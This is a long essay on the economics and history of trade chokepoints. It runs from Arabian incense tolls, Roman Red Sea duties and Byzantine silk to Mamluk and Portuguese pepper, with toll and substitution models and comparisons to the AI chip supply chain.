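# Control of Trade Chokepoints, from the Incense and Spice Routes to the AI Chip Supply Chain

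## What it takes to control a trade route

A trade chokepoint is a place, firm or process that a trade must pass through and that is hard to replace. The word first meant a physical passage such as a strait. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) still uses it only in that sense, but much recent writing on economic power also applies it to payment systems and technologies. For about two thousand years, states and trading companies have sought wealth or power by controlling chokepoints. They have fought over the roads that carried Arabian incense, the sea lanes and islands of the Asian spice trade, and now the few firms that make artificial intelligence (AI) chips. What conditions let a holder keep control, and what ends it?

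One account, the Spice Route pattern, is that a power seizes a chokepoint and raises the price or denies passage. This gives everyone else a reason to smuggle, find another route or produce the good themselves, and their efforts eventually end its control. This is a claim about causes, and it could be false. A holder might charge heavily for generations without anyone finding a way round. Control might end because of a lost war or a change in taste rather than because of smugglers or rival growers. A cautious holder might charge so little that nobody looks for an alternative.

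Without a date, the word "until" also makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any chokepoint that still holds can be described as one that has not failed yet. How long control has to last depends on what the holder wants from it. A company that loses its monopoly after a century and a half has still done very well, and a government that wants to hold back a rival's technology for five years needs control only for that long.

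### From grower to kitchen, from machine to cloud

In the late Middle Ages, spices reached European buyers through a chain of people who mostly never met. Pepper grew in south-western India, among other places, while cloves and nutmeg came from a few small islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. Growers sold to local merchants, who sold to shippers, whose vessels crossed the Indian Ocean on the seasonal monsoon winds to the Red Sea or the Persian Gulf. Camels and river boats carried the spices on to Mediterranean ports such as Alexandria, where Venetian merchants bought them for Italy and the towns beyond the Alps. Rulers and cities taxed the goods along the way. Fordham University's *Rules of the Toll-Gatherers at Freiburg, 1178* lists a charge of 4 denarii, or silver pennies, on pepper, cumin and incense, the same as on wax or oil.

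Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, also reaches its users through a long chain. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines for EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs, use these machines to make processors. The largest foundry company is TSMC in Taiwan. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory in stacks beside it. The result is an accelerator, a chip for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. Cloud companies install accelerators in data centres and rent them out. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of this chain is and found many competitors near the user and very few near the lithography machines. Governments add another point of control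 through export licences, which give permission to send controlled goods, or access to them, abroad.

Pepper has to be physically delivered to the people who use it, but an AI accelerator can stay where it is while a customer in another country uses it over a network without owning it. This arrangement is known as remote access, and it matters a good deal for control.

### How high a toll can go

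The holder of a chokepoint can charge for passage (a toll) or refuse passage to a chosen party (denial). A toll earns money only while trade flows, so a holder who collects tolls wants traffic and loses the toll on any trade it blocks.

Suppose a load of pepper costs 10 coins at the port of loading, carrying it through a strait costs another 20, and buyers at the far end will pay up to 100. If there is no other route, the holder of the strait can charge up to 70 before the trade stops. If a caravan road can carry the same load for 50, no merchant will pay a toll above 30, because at 31 the road is cheaper. The highest possible toll is the smaller of the extra cost of the best bypass and what remains of the buyer's price after other costs.

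Smuggling is also a bypass, and the holder can raise its cost with patrols. If patrols seize one load in five, a smuggler has to buy and ship five loads to deliver four. Each delivered load then costs 37.5 instead of 30, so smuggling pays once the toll exceeds 7.5 (assuming a caught smuggler loses only the cargo). If patrols seize every second load, each delivered load costs 60 and the ceiling on the toll is back at 30. But patrols also cost money, so a holder can have excellent control of a strait and make no profit from it.

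Transplanting means moving production itself, as seedlings, silkworm eggs or know-how, to a place outside the holder's control. Most of the cost comes at the start. Suppose pepper shipped through a strait costs 30 a load before the toll, and planters elsewhere could grow and deliver it for 45 once they had cleared land and waited for the vines to bear. If the toll is 10, pepper through the strait sells for 40 and the planters have no reason to start. If the toll is 30, it sells for 60, and on 1,000 loads a year the planters would earn 15,000 towards their initial outlay. Once they have planted, they will keep growing pepper as long as it sells for more than 45, so the holder can't drive them out just by lowering the toll a little, and can never again charge more than 15. This is the simplest form of the Spice Route pattern, in which a high toll pays for the competitor. A holder content with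 a toll of 10 might have kept the trade indefinitely.

### Several holders on one route

So far the buyers have had a single maximum price. In most markets the quantity they buy falls gradually as the price rises. Let the price be P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of loads sold, and leave out all costs except tolls. A single holder who charges t lets through 100 − t loads and earns t(100 − t). That is greatest at a toll of 50, which brings in 2,500. (A bypass with an extra cost of 30 would cap the toll at 30 and the income at 2,100.)

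If two castles on the same river set their own tolls at the same time, the first earns t₁(100 − t₁ − t₂), which is greatest when t₁ = (100 − t₂)/2. The same rule applies to the second castle, and both can satisfy it only by charging 33.3 each. Merchants then pay 66.7 in total, and there is a third less trade than under a single holder. The two castles together also earn less than the single holder did.

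| Holders on the route | Toll at each gate | Merchant's total toll | Loads carried | Holders' joint income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

The reason is that a higher toll at one gate drives away loads that would have paid at every gate, while the holder who raises it loses only his own share of that revenue. Economists call this double marginalisation. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces the idea to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined separate monopolists of copper and zinc selling to makers of brass, which needs both. A year later Charles Ellet, an American engineer, worked out the case of canals and railways and concluded that splitting a line between two companies raises the toll by a third, which is the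 step from 50 to 66.7. If the holders set their tolls one after another, merchants usually pay even more. With the demand above, the first holder charges 50 and the second adds 25, for a total of 75. Linnemer shows that tolls set in sequence are lower than tolls set at the same time only if the demand curve is strongly convex.

This gives a holder an added motive for conquest, because a rival's castle is worth more to him than to its current owner. When two castles set tolls separately, each earns 1,111. If one captures the other, its earnings rise to 2,500, a gain of 1,389. Merchants also gain, because the total toll falls to 50. The two holders can get the same result without fighting by forming an alliance that sets one toll and divides the proceeds.

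The Rhine is a real case of many gates on one route. *Tolling the Rhine in 1254* (Gardner, Gaston and Masson, 2002) counts 79 places that took tolls on the river and its tributaries at some point between 800 and 1800. The Holy Roman Emperors reserved the power to grant toll rights, which gave them at least a way to limit the number of tolls. In 1804, according to Klemann (2013), France pressed the Empire into an agreement that replaced all 32 tolls on the stretch between Switzerland and the Netherlands with a single tax.

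Holders can avoid this loss by bargaining. In the model in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber, 2016), when a buyer needs several sellers' inputs together, the sellers bargain with the buyer and reach the outcome with the highest joint profit. *Double marginalization in the pricing of complements* (Alexandrov, Pittman and Ukhaneva, 2025), a study of coal shipments on American railways, likewise points out that separate owners could all gain by cutting their charges to the level that a single owner would choose. The loss in the table occurs when holders cannot strike a bargain or do not trust one another to keep it, as is the case for a fair number of rulers.

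Tolls fall when gates stand side by side rather than one behind another. If merchants can choose between two rivers, the holders of the gates undercut each other. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) makes the same point about dependence between countries. Whoever controls the only foreign channel for something vital holds a chokepoint, but nobody does if there are several channels, although keeping several open is less efficient.

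If ten castles line a river, the holder of any one can stop a boat, even if the other nine holders would let it pass. A chain with many indispensable stages in different hands, such as the AI compute supply chain, is therefore poorly suited to collecting tolls but well suited to refusing passage.

### What denial costs the buyer

A holder loses money when it shuts a party out. In the single-holder example, if that party used to buy 30% of the loads, the holder gives up 750 of its 2,500. Threatening to shut the party out may cost the holder nothing. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains that a country will give in to a demand if complying would harm it less than losing the supply. The paper also notes that this power is hard to measure, because a threat that works is never carried out. The embargoes that historians can count are therefore,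 to some extent, threats that failed.

How much a refusal hurts depends on what else the buyer can get. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one supplier becomes 1% dearer relative to another, the buyer's purchases from it fall by about σ percent relative to the other. In the standard model, the cost of one unit of the combined input is

P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

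where pᵢ is each supplier's price and aᵢ expresses how well its product suits the buyer. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. Take away suppliers with a combined share s, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. The cost therefore rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Loses 50% of supply | Loses 80% | Loses 90% | Loses 95% |
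|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 2.4 times | 7.9 times | 19 times | 47 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |

Market share alone is a poor guide to power, because a buyer who loses 95% of supply at σ = 5 suffers less than one who loses 80% at σ = 2. As σ falls towards 1, the factor grows without limit, because the buyer cannot do without even a small supplier.

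*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much the price of a country's foreign supplies rises when a dominant state, or "hegemon", withholds the part it controls. The paper sets σ at 6 for goods and other non-financial services and at 1.78 for financial services, in effect the values in the top and bottom rows of the table. The gap between those rows helps explain the paper's main estimate, from 2019 data, that American power rests heavily on finance. In many countries the United States and its allies provide more than 80 or 90% of foreign financial services. China's power comes almost wholly from manufacturing.

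The full measure combines this formula with how easily a country can fall back on its own producers and how much the input matters to its economy. Two assumptions limit how well it applies to a sudden embargo. The first is that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, so the first months could be much worse than the measure suggests. The second is that the remaining suppliers keep their old prices, which is reasonable when the target is a small country but doubtful when it is a very large one, because its purchases will bid those prices up.

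In their plain-language account, Clayton and colleagues argue that the step from 95% control down to 85% is far larger than it looks, because the target has almost no alternatives at 95% while the holder's leverage dwindles at 85%. The formula supports the first claim better than the second. At σ = 2, the step reduces the buyer's costs from 20 times their old level to 6.7 times, which still leaves the holder with considerable leverage. The argument is stronger for the first alternative supplier. In a simplified version of their measure, power from an input varies with the logarithm of the cost factor. A rival that grows from 1% to 10% of the market then cuts the holder's power in half, while the next ten points remove only about another 15% of the original amount.

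Their example is Russia, which developed a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones after invading Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They conclude that a hegemon can gain by binding itself to make fewer demands, because other countries will then see less need to build alternatives. In the pepper example, this corresponds to the holder charging 10 instead of 30. Such a promise is hard to make believable, because a holder who could charge 30 tomorrow has every reason to say that it won't.

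An input's share of total cost also matters, and it affects tolls and denial differently. Akimitsu points out that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by 1% times that input's share of the cost. If a refined metal makes up a hundredth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1%, and the chipmaker will pay. But the chipmaker can't make the chip without the metal, so buyers of such inputs have far more to fear from losing the supply than from a higher price. A toll on such an input is limited by buyers' ability to bypass the collector, and hardly at all by what they are willing to pay.

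### Dependence and the view from the hub

The economist Albert Hirschman explained the political side of this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade between the wars to gain leverage over its neighbours. As Clayton and colleagues summarise the argument, Hirschman rejected the view that trade must be harmless because both sides enter it freely and gain from it. Even when both gain, one side may be able to do without the trade far more easily, which gives it power over the other. He advised small countries to protect themselves by not doing too large a share of their trade with any one great power.

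To measure the danger, he devised an index of concentration now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. One supplier with the whole market gives 10,000, four equal suppliers give 2,500, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index is quick to calculate and makes very different markets comparable. But it leaves out σ, so it does not show whether buyers could replace a dominant supplier within a month or would still be unable to after ten years.

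Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks, in which most traffic runs through a few hubs. Businesses usually create these hubs, because a network is cheaper to run through a centre and becomes more useful as more people join. A state with authority over a hub can then cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody.

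Their main example of both is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a competing system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 SWIFT had become a chokepoint itself, serving some 11,000 institutions and carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needs European cooperation to shut anyone out. American authorities can make the companies at the internet's hubs hand over information, but they lack domestic institutions that would let them demand another country's removal from the network. Farrell and Newman conclude that having a hub is not enough. A state also needs laws and agencies that can act there, and if the hubs are spread across several countries, it needs the others to agree.

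Their view of how long such power lasts tends to go against the Spice Route pattern. They argue that hubs reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, since a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time. But they also mention that before the First World War, Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by developing wireless. The two accounts of power conflict less than they seem to. Replacing SWIFT worldwide would be extremely hard, but a country that fears being cut off needs only a second channel that works well enough, and by Clayton and colleagues' calculations that channel can be quite small.

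### Six conditions

The holder of a chokepoint needs six things to control who gets a good and to keep that control. A holder who only wants to collect a toll can do without the fourth.

1. **A narrow passage or source.** The trade has to converge somewhere. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory ordinary commodities that have many suppliers and need no common infrastructure, because there is no hub to seize.

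2. **No cheap bypass.** The cost that counts is the cost to whoever has most reason to go round, and it changes as ships, roads and techniques improve. A party under denial will accept a detour that no merchant would choose for profit.

3. **Traffic the holder can see and stop.** To refuse one party and serve the rest, a holder must know whose cargo is whose. Small and valuable goods make this hard. So do intermediaries who buy openly and resell quietly, and so does a service that crosses the border as data.

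4. **A holder who prefers denial to revenue when the two conflict.** A treasury that lives on the toll, or a company whose best customer is the party under the ban, will look for exceptions.

5. **Buyers who cannot produce the good.** Climate may prevent them, or secrecy, or skills that take decades to acquire. A barrier of climate falls once somebody finds similar soil elsewhere and a few living plants. A barrier of skill tends to wear down gradually, and faster if buyers expect to need the skill.

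6. **Agents and allies who hold the line.** When the toll is 30, a merchant can offer the officer at the gate 20 and both come out ahead, at the holder's expense. Allies face a similar temptation on a larger scale. They give up sales for the sake of a policy that somebody else chose, and they will want a share of the benefit or a reason to fear the consequences of leaving.

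## Incense, silk and the first attempts at bypass, to AD 600

Arabian incense met the first of these conditions unusually well. Frankincense and myrrh are resins that ooze from small trees when harvesters cut the bark. People around the Mediterranean burned frankincense for their gods and at funerals, and used myrrh mostly in perfumes and medicines. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the trees grew only in southern Arabia, Ethiopia and Somalia. The Arabian groves were in what are now Yemen and southern Oman. More than 2,000 kilometres of mostly dry country separated them from Gaza, where the caravans of the Incense Route reached the Mediterranean.

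A camel can go without water for days, but a large caravan has to travel from well to well. Kings held the wells and the walled towns near them and charged everyone who stopped, so a merchant could avoid the tax only by going without the water.

Buyers knew very little about where these goods came from. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus reported in *The Histories, Book III* that winged serpents guarded the frankincense trees and that cinnamon came from the nests of great birds. Five centuries later, the Roman official Pliny the Elder dismissed the cinnamon tales in *Natural History* as inventions to raise the price. He thought cinnamon came from Ethiopia, which was probably wrong too, since the spice now sold under that name comes from South and South-East Asia.

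### Paying all the way to Gaza

The geographer Strabo, writing under Augustus and Tiberius, counted four peoples in the far south of Arabia: the Minaeans, the Sabaeans, the Qatabanians and the people of Hadramawt, the main frankincense country. According to Pliny, camels carried the frankincense harvest to Hadramawt's capital, Sabota (now Shabwa), which kept one gate open for it. Turning a loaded camel off the high road was a capital offence. Priests took a tenth for their god before anyone could sell. The next people, the Gebbanites, levied a tax for their king. The road from their capital to Gaza had 65 stages, along which merchants paid for water, fodder, lodging and various taxes. Secretaries, guards and gatekeepers also took a share. Pliny puts the total at 688 denarii (the standard Roman silver coin) a camel. Roman customs officers then charged again at the coast.

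The Nabataeans held the northern end. Their capital, Petra, had springs inside a ring of rock and mostly desert outside. They also had a Red Sea port, Leuke Kome, which an anonymous merchant from Egypt describes in *The Periplus of the Erythraean Sea*, a handbook for traders. A centurion there collected a quarter of the goods that small boats brought from Arabia. Historians have argued over whether he served Rome or the Nabataean king Malichas. Halberstadt (2024), in *Έμπόρια, σταθμοί, λιμένες. Der Weihrauchhandel im Mare Erythraeum des ersten nachchristlichen Jahrhunderts*, uses the king's name to date the handbook to between AD 40 and 70.

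*The Roman state and Red Sea trade revenue* puts a camel load at 200 kilograms, or about 600 Roman pounds. At that weight, the charges on the road, 688 denarii a load, come to 1.15 denarii a pound. Pliny gives prices of 6, 5 and 3 denarii a pound for the three grades of frankincense, so the journey accounted for about a fifth of the price of the best and nearly two-fifths of the price of the cheapest. Part of this was the real cost of feeding and housing men and camels. Frankincense was still a luxury, and a pound of the best cost a skilled labourer about a week's wages, according to Livius' *Incense Route*.

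When the holders of chokepoints along a route set their tolls separately, the combined tolls tend to be too high, but the incense trade was still growing. Pliny writes that growers used to harvest once a year but added a second harvest because they could sell more.

One reason may be that merchants had a choice of road. Beeston (1979), in *Some observations on Greek and Latin data relating to South Arabia*, argues that there was probably never a single incense road. Caravans leaving Shabwa could skirt the southern edge of the sand desert or cross it by a gravel corridor, depending on circumstances. The idea of one compulsory road comes partly from a translation of Pliny. His Latin is usually taken to mean that frankincense could leave only through the land of the Gebbanites, but it doesn't contain the word "land" and can simply mean that the Gebbanites carried the frankincense. They would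 then have controlled the trade as privileged carriers rather than by owning a pass.

Beeston also distrusts Pliny's figure of 1,487½ miles from the Gebbanite capital to Gaza. The manuscripts give widely different figures, and nobody is likely to have measured a desert track to the half mile. Pliny gives no source for the 688 denarii either, and a total for one route can't have applied to every route.

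Pliny's claim that only Arabia produced frankincense is wrong, because the *Periplus* merchant found large amounts of it on the Somali coast. Pliny also describes some 3,000 families with a hereditary and sacred right to the trade, while the merchant saw the work done by royal slaves and convicts, many of whom died of disease or hunger. An interview in World History Encyclopedia's *The Wealthy Kingdoms of Ancient Arabia* suggests that the South Arabian "monopoly" may partly reflect how few texts survive. Pliny was probably wrong about the tight chain of command, though the tolls were real.

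### Rome tries force

Augustus annexed Egypt in 30 BC and soon afterwards sent its governor, Aelius Gallus, into Arabia with an army. Mayerson (1995), in *Aelius Gallus at Cleopatris (Suez) and on the Red Sea*, dates the expedition to 26/25 BC, and the army was probably back by 24. Strabo, a friend of Gallus, wrote the main account. Harland, in *Arabians*, sets it beside shorter ones by Pliny and Cassius Dio. Augustus had heard that the Arabians sold aromatics for gold and silver and never spent the proceeds abroad. He expected, in Strabo's words, "either to deal with wealthy friends or to master wealthy enemies".

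Gallus first built 80 warships, although the Arabians had almost no navy. He then built 130 transports for about 10,000 infantry, including 1,000 Nabataeans under their king's minister, Syllaeus, who had promised to guide the army. They lost many ships on the two-week crossing to Leuke Kome, where sickness kept them for a summer and a winter. The march south took six months. Several towns fell almost without a fight, and Strabo claims that about 10,000 Arabians and two Romans died in the one real battle. Gallus then besieged a town called Marsiaba for six days but gave up for lack of water when he was, according to his prisoners, two days' march from the incense country.

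The army got back to the coast in 60 days. Only seven men had died in combat, but hunger, exhaustion and disease had killed many more, and Dio thought that most of the army was lost. The shortage of water had made the caravan road very hard to conquer, as well as easy to tax. Beeston points out that the South Arabian states were notably warlike, and suspects that the Romans' opponents in the lopsided battle were farmers trying to protect their fields.

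Strabo blames Syllaeus, saying that the minister led the fleet among rocks and the army through waterless country. He also says Syllaeus claimed that no army could reach Leuke Kome by land, although caravans the size of armies regularly went there from Petra. Syllaeus supposedly hoped that the Romans would destroy his rivals and then die of hunger. Mayerson notes that scholars also blame Gallus's miscalculations, and Strabo had reason to defend Gallus, who was his friend. Strabo doesn't mention it, but Syllaeus may simply have wanted to protect the trade through Petra, which his people stood to lose if Rome reached the growers. The Romans later beheaded Syllaeus for this and other crimes.

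### Sailing round the toll-takers

By the time Strabo wrote, most aromatics no longer took the northern caravan road from Leuke Kome to Petra and on to the Mediterranean. Ships landed them at Myos Hormos, on the Egyptian side of the Red Sea, camels carried them to Koptos on the Nile, and boats took them down to Alexandria. On a journey up the Nile with Gallus, Strabo learned that as many as 120 ships a year sailed from Myos Hormos to India, compared with only a few under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that Augustus overthrew. *The Roman state and Red Sea trade revenue* warns that Strabo wanted to make the Ptolemies look bad.

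The long crossing depended on the monsoon. In summer the wind over the Arabian Sea blows from the south-west, towards India, and in winter it reverses. A ship that left Egypt in July could sail down the Red Sea, cross the open ocean with the wind behind it and return a few months later. The *Periplus* credits a pilot named Hippalus with discovering the open-sea route, though Indian and Arabian sailors probably knew these winds long before. Earlier voyagers had kept close to the shore in small vessels, or had stopped at Aden, where cargoes from Egypt and India met. By the time the *Periplus* was written, one of the local kings had destroyed the old town. Aden was now a village with good drinking water, and ships no longer had to stop there to trade.

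The monsoon crossing let the pepper trade bypass Arabia completely. Large ships sailed straight to Muziris, on the south-west coast of India, and loaded pepper there.

Control of the frankincense trade shifted to the coast. The king of Hadramawt had the harvest brought to his capital or to the port of Cana, and he kept a fort and a storehouse on the cape at Syagrus. At Moscha, farther east, frankincense lay in unguarded heaps, but no ship could leave with even a grain without the king's permission. He still controlled the source and could now sell to ships as well as caravans. The people who had lived off the road between him and Gaza lost some of their income, but not all of it, since the *Periplus* and Pliny were still describing their charges some 80 to 100 years after Gallus.

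Somalia was a more serious threat to the king. The merchant found large quantities of top-grade frankincense there. The coast had no king, only a chief in each market town, and any ship from Egypt could call there.

### Rome takes a quarter

The sea route ended at Egyptian ports, which Rome owned. The Muziris papyrus, from the middle of the second century AD, gives some idea of how Rome taxed the trade. It is translated on the website Attalus as *Valuation of Cargo on a Ship from India*. One side contains part of a loan contract for a trading voyage. The borrower promises to bring the goods across the desert under guard to the public tax warehouses at Koptos, and then by river to the warehouse in Alexandria that received the quarter-tax. The goods would be under the lender's seal at both places. If the borrower failed to repay, the lender could seize the cargo, pay the tax and keep or sell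 "the three parts which will be left".

The other side lists the value of goods from a ship called the *Hermapollon*, including ivory and 60 boxes of nard, a perfume plant from the Ganges. The customs study puts the three quarters left after duty at about 6.9 million sesterces (four to the denarius). The whole cargo was therefore worth about 9.2 million, and the state's quarter was about 2.3 million. A legionary then earned 1,200 sesterces a year, so the duty on one ship would have paid about 1,900 soldiers for a year.

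Merchants may have paid duty again on goods they sent from Alexandria to other provinces. Strabo mentions double duties, which the historian Federico De Romanis interprets as a second 25% duty on export. Charged on the remaining three-quarters, it would take 18.75% of the original value, for a total of 43.75%. Even a single 25% duty was comparable with everything a merchant paid on the caravan road. At Pliny's price for the best frankincense, it would be 1.5 denarii a pound, against 1.15 for the journey from Shabwa, though officials probably valued goods below their retail price.

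Some historians have multiplied the *Hermapollon*'s duty by Strabo's 120 ships to estimate revenue of up to 270 million sesterces a year. *The Roman state and Red Sea trade revenue* shows why that is too high. The two figures come from dates more than 150 years apart, and the *Hermapollon* was probably an unusually large ship that could carry some 625 tonnes. A fleet of 120 such ships would have needed 375,000 camel loads to carry its cargo across the desert. A more realistic mix of ships would have brought in perhaps 75 to 120 million sesterces a year, or 8 to 15% of the imperial budget.

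This toll was harder to escape than the Arabian ones. Halberstadt describes the 25% toll as a duty at the empire's frontiers, so a merchant who avoided Egypt would still expect to pay on reaching the Roman market. Rome halved the rate to 12.5% at some point between AD 174 and 227. Traffic on the Red Sea was falling by then, and Rome may have cut the rate to tempt merchants back.

### Persia buys the whole cargo

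Byzantium, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, had a worse problem with silk, because the toll went to Persia, with which it was often at war. The Chinese kept secret how to make silk, and Persian merchants handled most of the supply, whether it came overland or by sea. The historian Alexander Vasiliev describes constant interruptions to the trade and prices that at times rose to "unbelievable figures".

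In about 531 the emperor Justinian sent an ambassador, Julianus, to the Christian kingdom of Aksum, in what are now Ethiopia and Eritrea. According to *History of the Wars*, by the contemporary historian Procopius, Justinian proposed that the Aksumites buy silk from Indian traders and sell it to the Byzantines. They could keep the profit, because Justinian only wanted to stop paying Persia. He also asked the Himyarites of Yemen, whose king was then an Aksumite client, to invade Persia by land.

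Both kings agreed, but neither did what he had promised. The Himyarites thought the desert too wide and the Persians too strong. A later ruler of Yemen did set out once but turned back almost immediately. The silk plan failed because Persian merchants, who lived near the ports where the Indian ships first put in, usually bought entire cargoes and left nothing for the Aksumites.

The Persians also had good reason to outbid Aksum's merchants. Competition between the two would have lowered prices, so the Persians stood to lose more from Aksum's entry than Aksum stood to gain. This holds only if the Persian merchants acted together or a few large ones dominated the trade, and Procopius doesn't say whether either was true.

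Aksum also had limited means to help Justinian. Vasiliev thinks that Byzantium turned to Aksum because it had too few ships of its own in the Red Sea, and that Aksumite merchants couldn't match Persian influence in India. When an earlier emperor, Justin, helped Aksum attack Yemen, together they gathered about 50 ships, most of them probably small. Procopius adds that the Ethiopians sewed their boats together with cord because they had no iron, and that Roman law set the death penalty for selling it to them.

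### Silkworm eggs

Some twenty years later, there was another way around Persia. Monks who had lived in Serinda, a country probably in Central Asia, told Justinian that worms made silk. In the passage known as *The Roman Silk Industry*, Procopius explains that live worms wouldn't survive the journey but their eggs would, and that people hatched the eggs by covering them with dung for warmth. Justinian promised a large reward, and the monks went back, returned with eggs and fed the hatched worms on mulberry leaves.

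The worms could multiply fast, since one moth lays several hundred eggs. But mulberry trees need some years of growth before anyone can strip their leaves regularly, and workers had to learn to unwind a cocoon without breaking the thread. Procopius says only that silk-making in the empire began at this point. He could hardly have known more, because he was writing when Justinian had reigned for almost twenty-five years (Feltham 2009, *Justinian and the International Silk Trade*), which is about when the eggs arrived.

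Foreign silk still had a market in 568, when an embassy from the Turks, led by a merchant from Sogdiana in Central Asia, came to Constantinople hoping to sell silk by a route that avoided Persia. Another Byzantine writer, Theophanes, says the emperor surprised the visitors by showing them silkworms at work. The empire was therefore producing its own silk within about fifteen years, but this probably could not replace most imports for at least several decades.

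Theophanes gives a different account of the smuggling, in which a Persian brought the eggs hidden in a hollow stick. Historians generally accept that silkworms reached Byzantium in Justinian's reign but are much less sure who carried them, or from where. The monks were certainly too optimistic in promising that the empire would never need to buy silk from Persia again.

### The six conditions in the two trades

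| Condition | Arabian incense | Silk through Persia |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage or source | Few groves, but several roads out of them | Supply from the East, mostly through Persian hands |
| No cheap bypass | Failed on the caravan road once ships took over; partly held at the groves | Held against Aksum; weaker once the Turks offered a northern route |
| Traffic the holder can see and stop | Yes, at wells and harbours | Yes for bales of silk, no for eggs |
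| Prefers denial to revenue | No; the kings wanted sales | Unclear; war interrupted a trade that paid in peacetime |
| Buyers cannot produce the good | Yes | Yes, until about 552 |
| Agents and allies hold the line | Mostly, though officials took their own cut | Yes; merchants profited from keeping rivals out |

People tried to transplant incense trees. Pliny mentions some at Sardis, in what is now western Turkey, and cites King Juba for others in Egypt, where the Ptolemies had introduced them. He still calls Arabia the only producer, so these trees, growing in the wrong climate, can't have yielded enough to threaten the Arabian growers. Silk was easier to transplant because silkworms could live wherever mulberries grew, and a thief could carry enough eggs in one hand to start an industry. Smugglers later spread spice growing in a similar way, by carrying off seedlings.

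The two cases fit the Spice Route pattern unevenly. Heavy charges on the caravan road gave merchants a reason to go by sea, but they also needed the monsoon winds and a secure base in Egypt, and the sea route would have suited bulky pepper even without those charges. With silk, the war motivated Justinian at least as much as the price did. It is also unclear whether the silkworm eggs ended Persia's hold on the trade, because Arab armies had destroyed the Persian empire by 651, within a century of the eggs' arrival.

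## Portugal's attempt to close the spice route, 1498-1622

In the fifteenth century, most of Europe's pepper came up the Red Sea, as it had in Roman times. Ships carried it from Calicut, on the south-west coast of India, to Jidda, the port of Mecca, and other ships or caravans took it on to Egypt and Syria. The Mamluk sultans ruled both countries. Venetians bought the pepper in Alexandria, Beirut and Damascus and shipped it to Europe. Arbel (2004), in *The Last Decades of Venice's Trade with the Mamluks*, knows of no Egyptian or Syrian merchant who took part in this trade beyond Mamluk territory. The Venetians had no route of their own to the Indian Ocean, so each side depended on the other.

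### The sultan's pepper

For a long time Egypt's sultans mostly taxed the spice trade and left the buying and selling to a loose group of merchants called the Karimis. Ashtor (1983), in *Levant Trade in the Later Middle Ages*, traces how this changed. As Egypt lost people and farmland, the sultans' income from land fell. They borrowed from the Karimis (a million dirhams from three of them in 1394) and then began dealing in pepper themselves. In 1413 a sultan's agent bought pepper in Mecca for 5,000 dinars and sold it in Egypt for 12,000.

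At the start of the spice fair each October, the Venetians had to buy a fixed quantity of the sultan's stock at more than the market price. Auctions came next, and the Venetian consul had to pay the sultan's agent a fee before private merchants could offer their pepper. After that, anyone could trade freely. The Muslim merchants put off the auctions until a few days before the Venetian galleys sailed, and the Venetians complained year after year.

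Sultan Barsbay, who ruled from 1422 to 1438, wanted much more. Captains from India had begun to avoid Aden because officials there extorted money from them, and Mamluk officials welcomed them at Jidda. In 1424 Barsbay took control of the Hijaz, the region around Mecca and Jidda. Ashtor thinks he first tried to reserve the pepper trade for himself at the end of 1426, while other historians date his monopoly to 1428, 1429 or 1432. Meloy (2003), in *Imperial strategy and political exigency*, argues that Barsbay had no fixed policy that could be given a single date. Barsbay began by making merchants send their goods through Cairo. When he failed to secure the revenues of the Hijaz, he tightened the restrictions on merchants to make up for the loss.

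Barsbay failed in the Hijaz because he could not govern it without local help. He had installed one of his officers as co-ruler of Mecca, but less than two years later he reinstated the sharif, the local ruler he had deposed. He eventually had to give the sharif part of the revenue from Jidda as well, according to *Economic Intervention and the Political Economy of the Mamluk State* (Meloy, 2005).

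Barsbay's successors kept the forced sales but not the monopoly. Lane (1968), in *Pepper Prices before da Gama*, found that in the later fifteenth century the Venetians bought about 210 sporte of pepper a year from the sultan, at 80 to 100 ducats each. This was about a tenth of what they shipped from Alexandria. Even if the sultan charged twice the market price, he raised the average cost of their pepper by only about 10%, an increase the Venetians could tolerate, and they kept returning to buy.

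### Round Africa

Vasco da Gama reached Calicut in 1498 by sailing round the Cape of Good Hope. That voyage made little money, but his second, in 1502-03, brought back about 1,700 tons of spices, roughly what Venice imported in a year. *Did Vasco da Gama Matter for European Markets?* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2005) cites an estimate that the second voyage returned a profit of 400%. But between 1500 and 1634, Portugal lost at sea 28% of the ships it sent to India.

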